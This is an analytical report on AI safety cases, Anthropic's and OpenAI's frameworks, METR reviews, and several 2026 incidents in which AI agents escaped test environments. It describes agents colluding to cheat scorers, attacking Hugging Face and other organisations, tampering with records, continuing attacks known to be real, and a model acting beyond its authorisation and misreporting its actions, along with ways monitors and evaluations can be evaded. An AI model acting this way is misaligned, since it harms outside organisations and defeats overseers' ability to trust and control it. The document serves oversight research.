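The table shows how the requirements would change if one fact about Quill changed and the others stayed the same.

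| Change to Quill | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use it only to summarise published papers | It stays at the same level, but its internal use is probably no longer high-risk | It probably no longer crosses the threshold | No change |
| It becomes as useful to every researcher as a strong mid-career engineer | No change unless AI progress accelerates substantially | No change to the threshold, though heavier reliance could raise the risk | It reaches High in self-improvement and needs strong security controls |
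| It can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended networks | It may reach the critical cyber level, which adds security requirements | No cyber threshold, but an argument from inability becomes harder to make | It reaches High in cybersecurity and needs misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
| Tests reveal a tendency to deceive its users | The company can no longer rely on good propensities and needs adequate safeguards | The company must report the finding, and any argument for safety has to rely more on restrictions and monitoring | No misalignment safeguards required while it stays below High |

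Google's framework gives the best result for Quill as described, because somebody has to accept the risk before Quill works on sensitive code. But that result depends on the tests. If Quill hid its awareness and stealth, Google could conclude that it had reached no level and treat it as acceptable, however much of the company's code it wrote. Anthropic's threshold also requires some ability, which a model might hide, but it is less vulnerable to this because the company can establish Quill's access and its own reliance on Quill from its records.

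## How safety cases combine limits on ability, evidence of alignment and control

A company that wants to let Quill, the invented coding model, write sensitive code needs an argument that the risk is acceptable. The frameworks describe only parts of that argument. Developers have begun to write out the whole argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given use of a system is acceptably safe.

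Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define them as arguments about a system "in a given context". A case for letting Quill summarise published papers therefore wouldn't justify letting it write training code. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to developing a model as well as deploying it, and deals mainly with internal deployment. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept.

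A capability test produces a result, such as a score below 50%. A safety case must connect that result to a conclusion about harm through steps that a critic can challenge one at a time. If the conclusion depends on a step with little evidence, the company can gather more evidence or give the model less access.

### Three arguments for the same model

Quill's company could argue that Quill cannot cause a catastrophe, that it would not, or that the company's safeguards would stop it.

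The inability argument is that Quill cannot cause harm, and its evidence comes from capability tests. It is most convincing for weak models and gets harder to make with each new one. The propensity argument is that Quill would not cause harm. As evidence, the company could point to how it trained Quill, how Quill behaved in alignment tests and what it did in months of real work. This argument can hold for a model of any ability, provided the model hasn't been hiding its aims. The control argument is that Quill would be stopped if it tried to cause harm, and its evidence comes from code review, limits on access and adversarial tests of the monitoring. It should hold even if Quill is hostile, until Quill becomes too capable for the safeguards.

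A safety case is much stronger if each of these arguments is good enough alone, because a catastrophe then requires all of them to fail. But one argument may depend on another. Suppose the company's evidence that Quill would not cause harm is that nobody has ever seen it try. That evidence is reassuring only if Quill could not have tried unnoticed, which is a claim about its ability. If the argument about ability fails, the argument about propensity fails too.

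### From sabotage reports to risk reports

Anthropic began writing arguments of this kind before its policy required them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described their argument as practice for requirements that the Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. Until then, the policy's requirements had taken effect mainly because of misuse risks. They concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

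Anthropic published the pilot with an internal review and another from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the assessment covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that Anthropic meant it to apply to later models too, within a stated scope. Reusing the assessment saves work when a new model is only slightly better than the last, but the company has to notice when a model is too capable for the argument to apply.

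Anthropic promised more sabotage reports when it released Claude Opus 4.5, and wrote one in February 2026 for Opus 4.6, the model it had struggled to place below its research threshold. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse the model or contained commercially sensitive information, but its internal Stress-Testing Team and METR could read the full text. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but thought more analysis would improve some parts.

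Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy turned these single-model reports into a regular series covering several dangers. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and deals with misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, it was published on 14 August and describes the situation as of 15 July. Models changed so quickly in 2026 that a month's gap could leave the argument out of date by the time outsiders first read it.

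### Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed safety case of this kind that a developer has published, although Anthropic calls it a risk assessment. It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally.

Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model could weaken safety research, either by holding back effort across many tasks or by undermining particular projects. It could help a future misaligned model by inserting hidden flaws in code or poisoning training data. It could escape with its own weights, or keep running inside the company without authorisation. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

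Anthropic then divides misalignment by whether it knows about it and how widely it occurs. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic adds up the risk from known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Each risk is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent.

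Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition and so add no evidence. They are still useful because they show where the evidence has to come from. That evidence comes from eight numbered claims, which the table sorts by the line of argument each mostly belongs to.

| | Anthropic's claim and its stated confidence | Main line of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities | Cannot |
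| Claim 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | Would not |
| Claim 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | Would not |
| Claim 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is "low" | Would not, and partly cannot |
| Claim 5 | If the misalignment is known, or is unknown but context-dependent, any catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" | Would be stopped |
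| Claim 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | Would be stopped |
| Claim 7 | The threat modelling is "sufficient" | None: it supports the completeness of the argument |
| Claim 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low" | Mixed: it would be hard to do undetected, and few people have a motive |

Claim 1 matters most, because Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and restrain its models. As evidence for Claim 1, Anthropic reports that its models did poorly on tests of the skills this would take. Most of the evidence about propensity depends on Claim 1, since it consists of Anthropic looking for serious misalignment and not finding it.

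Claim 2 concerns misbehaviour that Anthropic has already seen, so it very likely exists. The argument is that the harm is small, because models misbehaved while trying too hard to finish a task and showed no sign of working towards a catastrophe.

For Claim 3, Anthropic combines four weaker claims. It judges unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" in the new models based on experience with its earlier ones, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, because the resulting misbehaviour was easy to see. It also thinks the particular training used for the new models was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment, and the alignment assessment leads it to consider such misalignment "unlikely". Taking all four claims together, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely".

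Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a company starts with a 20% chance of misalignment, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each of four findings halves the odds. The odds fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If two of the findings only repeat what the other two established, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. Claim 3 contains some of this repetition. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment are both reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown signs of misalignment, which depends on Claim 1.

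Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4 than in Claim 3, because misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances is easier to miss. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe, and that present models aren't good enough to do so. Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive type, since the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. The objection is strong because a model that behaved badly only when it was sure it wasn't being tested would pass every test, and its misalignment would count as context-dependent under Anthropic's definition however often it appeared in real work.

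### What the argument leaves out

Claim 7 addresses the possibility that a company rules out eight dangers and still suffers a ninth. Anthropic supports it essentially by saying that it thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that these were the plausible ways it found. Mowshowitz objects that the eight are not a fair sample of what might go wrong, because Anthropic had them in mind when it designed its defences. He compares this to testing a model on questions it has already seen. The eight dangers would be better evidence if somebody had listed them separately and Anthropic's existing defences had then turned out to cover them.

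Anthropic's definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains its models on. Mowshowitz thinks this is too narrow, because much of the harm in OpenAI's incidents that summer was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Anthropic can reasonably leave carelessness out of a section on deliberate sabotage, but a low risk rating in that section doesn't mean that the risk from careless agents is low.

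The overall rating for misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in February. The claims about naturally emerging misalignment in the eight pathways would have supported "very low" again on their own, but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees, and points out that the rating could hardly have been lower, because Anthropic put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low" and the overall risk includes that risk.

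### How much depends on the safeguards

Claims 5 and 6 both concern safeguards, but Anthropic expects much more from them in some situations than in others.

Most of Claim 5 concerns harm from internal use that Anthropic could still undo after discovering it. A model that wanted to cause such harm would probably have to try many times, often where Anthropic monitors, so staff would detect at least one attempt and act before the damage became catastrophic. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60. But if whatever hides one attempt also hides the others, the chance of catching any of the 60 may be little higher than 5%.

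Mowshowitz is sceptical for a different reason. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour from its models, so a serious attempt might not stand out. He also doubts that the company would notice, because it overlooked incidents in its own evaluations until a later review found them.

Repetition helps much less when a single success can't be undone. Anthropic therefore treats irreversible threats separately, mainly a model escaping with its weights or secretly continuing to run inside the company. It argues that it would probably limit the harm from either. Mowshowitz finds this the least convincing part of Claim 5 and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would end well. Claim 5 is also weaker for customers' use of the models. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely there than in internal use, but rates such harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

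Anthropic also says only "somewhat likely" in Claim 6, which concerns severe, undetected misalignment that is present almost everywhere. Here it relies less on its ability to limit the harm than on its belief that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. The lower confidence makes sense because if misalignment across a broad range of inputs went unnoticed through training, testing and months of work, Anthropic would have been badly wrong about what it could detect. Any copies of the model that helped with monitoring or code review might also be misaligned.

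Mowshowitz rejects even "somewhat likely", arguing that safeguards can hardly have dealt with a problem that nobody detected. This is true of monitoring but not of all safeguards. A model without internet access can't send its weights over the internet, whether or not anyone suspects it. Such restrictions are the main reason to expect any protection against an undetected problem.

The situation in Claim 6 is also the one AI control was designed for. Anthropic gives its safeguards their weakest rating there, and its argument relies mostly on evidence about the model's abilities and tendencies. Redwood's version of control would require the safeguards to be enough whatever the model's tendencies. Anthropic's case therefore includes control but doesn't meet Redwood's standard for it, and a reader who rejects the evidence about the model's tendencies has little reason to accept the conclusion.

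Safeguards support the conclusion more strongly when the misalignment is known or context-dependent. These may well be the more common kinds, and known misalignment certainly exists. Anthropic also deserves some credit for wording Claim 6 cautiously, because few outsiders could have contradicted a stronger claim about its defences.

### Multiplying the chances

A company could combine all three lines of argument in one figure. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that its model is able to cause a catastrophe if nothing stops it, a 10% chance that the model is misaligned enough to try, and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail. A catastrophe requires all three, so the company multiplies them to get 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

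This calculation is correct only if the three probabilities are independent. The company estimated the 30% and the 20% without assuming anything about the model's aims, but only a misaligned model can cause a catastrophe of this kind. The company therefore needs to estimate how likely a misaligned model is to be capable enough, and how often the safeguards would fail against it. Suppose the answers are 60% and 50%. The risk is then 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%, which is five times as high as before, although the chance of misalignment is still 10%.

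Testing alone can create this sort of dependence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and that half of those 100 are good at hiding it. An alignment assessment catches 45 of the 50 that hide it badly and 5 of the 50 that hide it well, and flags no aligned models. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned falls from 10% to about 5%. But 45 of the 50 misaligned models that pass are good at hiding it, so a misaligned model that has passed is much more likely to be dangerous than a misaligned model was before testing.

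A model can also affect the safeguards directly, for example if a company lets it work on monitoring tools. An honest model might improve the tools, but a misaligned one could weaken them. The chance that the safeguards fail could then depend heavily on the model's aims, even if the company has tested the finished tools.

The estimates of ability, misalignment and safeguard failure may also share evidence, so one mistake could make all three too low. If a company's tests underestimate what its model can do covertly, the company will also trust the alignment results too much and overrate its monitoring. Anthropic's admission about Claim 1 is an example of this.

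Dependence can sometimes lower the risk. If misaligned models are usually just reckless in trying to finish a task, they may be clumsier and easier to catch than the average model. With a 20% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is misaligned and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail, the risk would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. But the models that worry people most are competent and secretive, and for them dependence probably raises the risk.

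The remedy is to estimate each chance of failure on the assumption that the other protections have already failed. Control evaluations do this for the safeguards, because they assume the model is hostile. A company relying on control alone would also have to treat misalignment as certain. With the less favourable numbers, the combined chance is then 0.6 × 1 × 0.5, or 30%. To get back to 0.6% without any claim about alignment, the company would need safeguards that failed only 1% of the time. Few companies could show that today, which helps explain why Anthropic uses evidence about propensity despite the weaknesses of that evidence.

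### What METR could check

An outside reviewer who has only the safety case document can check whether its conclusion follows from its claims. The reviewer also needs access to data, systems or staff to check whether those claims are true.

METR's review of the misalignment section, dated 20 October 2026, was mostly of the more limited kind. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept its conclusions. METR expected different terms for future reviews because Anthropic had since announced that independent evaluators would get more information.

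Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. These positions are compatible, because a reviewer may think an argument is badly constructed and still believe its conclusion for other reasons, such as a general sense of what present models can do. A sound method could carry over to a stronger successor, but a general sense that present models are not capable enough to pose much risk would need replacing as soon as models improved. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's rating for July 2026 more than it supports the method behind that rating.

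The veto also limits what outsiders can learn from the review, even though Anthropic didn't use it. METR published this review without redactions, but under such terms readers can't be sure that an unfavourable one would be published.

METR had much better access when it assessed the report's section on automated AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with the February report, also drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review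 and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Model 2 was a noticeable step forward, scoring 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how far a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

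METR's view is consistent, because a warning threshold should come before serious danger. It also shows how a safety case differs from a threshold. If a company has to act when a model crosses a threshold, it matters whether the model has crossed it, even when everyone agrees that today's risk is low. A company that only has to argue that the risk is low can continue without settling that question.

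### Safety cases for a model still in training

OpenAI wants to use safety cases earlier, while a model is still in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, often using tools, and receives rewards for doing well. Because the model acts during training, it can do harm before there is a finished product to assess.

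The model's abilities are also changing. A developer might show at the start of a run that the model can't get out of a closed test environment, and find a month later that it can. According to The Indian Express, the technical safeguards that OpenAI proposed fall under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training supports the argument that the model would not cause harm, and the other two support the argument that safeguards would stop it. OpenAI did not make inability a separate category, which is sensible because the developer is making the model more capable.

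For alignment training, OpenAI suggested that developers check their training data with AI agents and by hand, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to earn rewards. For containment, developers would repeatedly attack the test environments and surrounding research systems, using copies of the model saved during the same run. They would first have to analyse the safety of those attacks, since a model trying to break out for a test could cause a real incident. For monitoring, OpenAI recommended live systems that miss very little and can automatically pause a run and alert a staff member.

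OpenAI also advised developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set levels at which this would block further progress. These thresholds concern the quality of the evidence, whereas those in safety frameworks mostly concern dangerous ability. They could stop a run because the developer no longer knows enough about the model, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. However, they would miss any recognition that the developer fails to detect.

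OpenAI doesn't claim that such documents would yet qualify as safety cases. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise it. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. If a stronger model can behave in ways that its predecessors never did, evidence about the predecessors is less useful just when the developer most needs it. Anthropic's first argument for Claim 3, which relies on experience with earlier models, has the same weakness.

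By November 2026, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes. It was also requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepted that this slowed its releases. OpenAI holds a safety review before each new stage to consider whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, so it is unclear how many decisions either body sees.

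Judging the protections together makes sense because no single one has to be perfect. OpenAI organises them in four layers and expects that if one fails, the others will prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. As with ability, misalignment and safeguard failure, the benefit depends on how independent the layers are. If each layer failed 10% of the time, independently, all four would fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a single cause could disable all four in 1% of cases, they would fail together about 100 times as often. A model good enough at deception might be such a cause, since it could pass the alignment tests and also mislead the monitors.

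The review before internal deployment is probably the hardest of these decisions, because OpenAI then starts to rely less on isolation and more on alignment, even though most of its evidence about alignment comes from the isolated environments, where the model had much less opportunity to do harm.

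## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 showed

Several times in 2026, models reached the internet from tests and training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had cut off from it, and some of the models broke into other organisations' systems. This happened during the developers' own testing and training, so a decision about whether to release a model would have come too late to prevent it.

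### The July attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July and over the next few days, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and limited private data. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

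Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, and it ran the test without the filters that protect its products, to measure the most the models could do.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It stopped the activity on its own systems and announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's own network on 19 July, nine days after the attack began, and its investigators linked it to the breach the next day. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model, according to an update to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026). It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could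 run code or use tools that could reach the internet.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and get onto the internet during training. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team opened an incident because agents had overloaded an internal service, but the leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been communicating with each other. They had the service repaired and let the evaluations resume, and the agents were back online by 8 July.

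OpenAI's monitors for misaligned reasoning were not running on this evaluation. The company later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors, so they might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

### What METR and Redwood found

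OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and took no payment.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used a shared message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

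Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating but kept going because they thought the scorer would reject it. They were wrong about how OpenAI's scorer worked, so the attack did not improve their scores.

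The agents also influenced each other. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, but one that had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after another agent told it to. A company therefore can't treat the agents' chances of misbehaving as independent.

AI control is meant to withstand a model that hides its intentions from the people overseeing it. In July, agents tried to tamper with records of their work, but the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In that respect, the attack was an easier test of OpenAI's defences than a scheming model would have been, yet the company took nine days to notice it. The attack provides little evidence about how well OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning works, because nobody had turned that monitoring on.

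### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

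Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring for misuse, though they had received their normal safety training.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

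- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company's system, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of it. Malicious software that it put online ran on 15 real systems, and it used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
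- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed the intrusions. The review found the earliest intrusions months after they happened, and without it nobody would have known about any of them.

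Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says the breaches led Anthropic to halt some training temporarily. If the entry is right, the two companies' responses were more alike than Anthropic's statement implied.

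### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in August: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra might be at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

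OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The pause therefore covered one phase of training for certain models, and other research continued. It is hard to say how much the capability threshold contributed to the pause, because OpenAI gave both reasons for it. The threshold's role is clearer in the earlier decision to stop Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements, because OpenAI announced that decision together with the finding that it could not rule out the Critical level.

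### The September breach

On 20 September, a research model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Its task was to find information about a person, not to pass a hacking test, and the search tool OpenAI had given it was returning irrelevant results.

This time the monitoring worked, and a person was reviewing the alert within about 20 minutes of the breach. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

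OpenAI's safety case for this work, as quoted in India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection alone did not stop the run.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Work on the other models resumed on 1 October. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) described an 11-day stop, but it counted from the breach, so the wider pause, which OpenAI decided on afterwards, may have been slightly shorter.

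OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a shutdown system that should fix the mechanical problem. But a person or monitoring system still has to order the shutdown, and in September people were confused about whether to do so. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system or figures on how often it has used it.

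The table compares these events with the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra later in September.

| Event | Capability threshold in play | Control measure in play | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Cybersecurity: OpenAI was measuring this ability, and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High | Isolated test environment and security alerts | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion | Isolation held neither before nor after the repair, monitoring of reasoning was off, and staff did not pass on warnings |
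| Anthropic's breaches, April to July | None: Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold | Test environment that Anthropic believed was offline | A later review found the breaches, and one model stopped unprompted | The environment had internet access, and nobody noticed at the time |
| OpenAI's pauses, August | Critical in cybersecurity, which OpenAI could not rule out for Astra | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI stopped work before it was sure about the threshold | The stronger protections were not ready when the test results arrived |
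| Network breach, September | None given as the reason for the stop | Internet restrictions, monitoring and an automatic stop | Monitoring raised an alert, and a person responded | The restrictions and the automatic stop |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September | None given as the reason | None: OpenAI relied on tests of behaviour | The tests found the problem before release | Training had produced a model worse at staying within its limits |

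### When the test is dangerous

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. To find out the most a model can do, testers remove some of its protections and give it very hard tasks and a long time to work on them. The tested version can therefore be more dangerous than any version a customer would get. The safeguards that a framework requires at a threshold may also not be in place, because the developer is still finding out whether the model has reached that threshold.

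Both companies said the safeguards on their released models would have prevented the breaches. This is plausible, and it means they had protected the public better from their released models than from their own tests.

Measuring hacking ability is a good reason to turn off refusals and automatic blocking, as OpenAI did, but not to leave monitoring off, because watching a model's reasoning needn't lower its score. OpenAI later tested Astra on similar tasks with its safeguards in "observation-only mode", which let them record what the model did without interfering.

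Testing a model with internet access shows more about what it could do in the real world, but also gives it a way to reach real targets. Anthropic raised this trade-off in its July post and called for a broader discussion of it. The company concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that did a million runs under similar conditions would expect about 43 harmful ones. As developers test more models on longer tasks, they will need controls that work even against behaviour too rare to show up in a small trial.

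The same problem arises after testing, when a company starts using a model internally. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes how OpenAI had already taken one internally deployed model offline to build new safeguards. He praised the decision but was dismayed that it counted as good news.

### Two reasons for holding a model back

In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, even though its tests suggested that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor. In one simulation based on the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A capability threshold is meant to trigger restrictions even when a model seems well behaved, because a model with Astra's hacking ability could still do great damage if a malicious user got control of it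 or if the tests of its behaviour were wrong.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided in late September not to. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable in telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

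OpenAI began releasing Astra less than a month after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level, because it believed its safeguards around the model's hacking ability were strong enough. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that it would keep the base model and train it further. A company can limit who uses a dangerous ability, but an agent that ignores its instructions is much harder to sell because every customer would be exposed to the problem.

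Evidence about propensity is also more reliable when it counts against a model. A model may pass a behaviour test only because it recognised the test, but a model trying to look harmless would have no reason to fail. OpenAI therefore had better grounds for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than for trusting Astra's good results.

Jain said that keeping a model within its permitted scope conflicts with getting it to persist through obstacles. The same conflict appeared in July, when OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible and that some tried increasingly risky methods. Developers want persistent agents because customers pay for finished work, so this problem will probably recur.

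### Misconfiguration or misalignment

Anthropic and OpenAI explained their incidents differently. Anthropic considered its breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said its models had done what it asked, acting on what it had told them about their environment, and it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic's models also reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out.

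This explains the unreleased research model's behaviour fairly well, since that model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. It doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after working this out. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Attacking a system known to be real would seem to count as misaligned under the definition in Anthropic's Risk Report, published two weeks later. Anthropic also conceded that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

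OpenAI concluded that the July attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. Some agents also wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorised and did it anyway.

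But the test conditions clearly contributed too. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of evaluation with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software around the model, its tendency to attack infrastructure in some cases fell more than a hundredfold. A sceptic could reasonably say that OpenAI shouldn't have been surprised by the hacking, because it had trained the model to hack, reduced its refusals and given it an impossible hacking task. That objection is weaker for the September breach, where the task was an ordinary search.

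The disagreement matters little for designing controls, because an isolated environment has to hold whether the model inside it is malicious, overzealous or mistaken. It matters much more for predicting what happens next. If the cause was a badly configured test, repairing it solves most of the problem, but if it was a tendency the model learned in training, that tendency will carry over into the model's other work.

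### How much the evidence can bear

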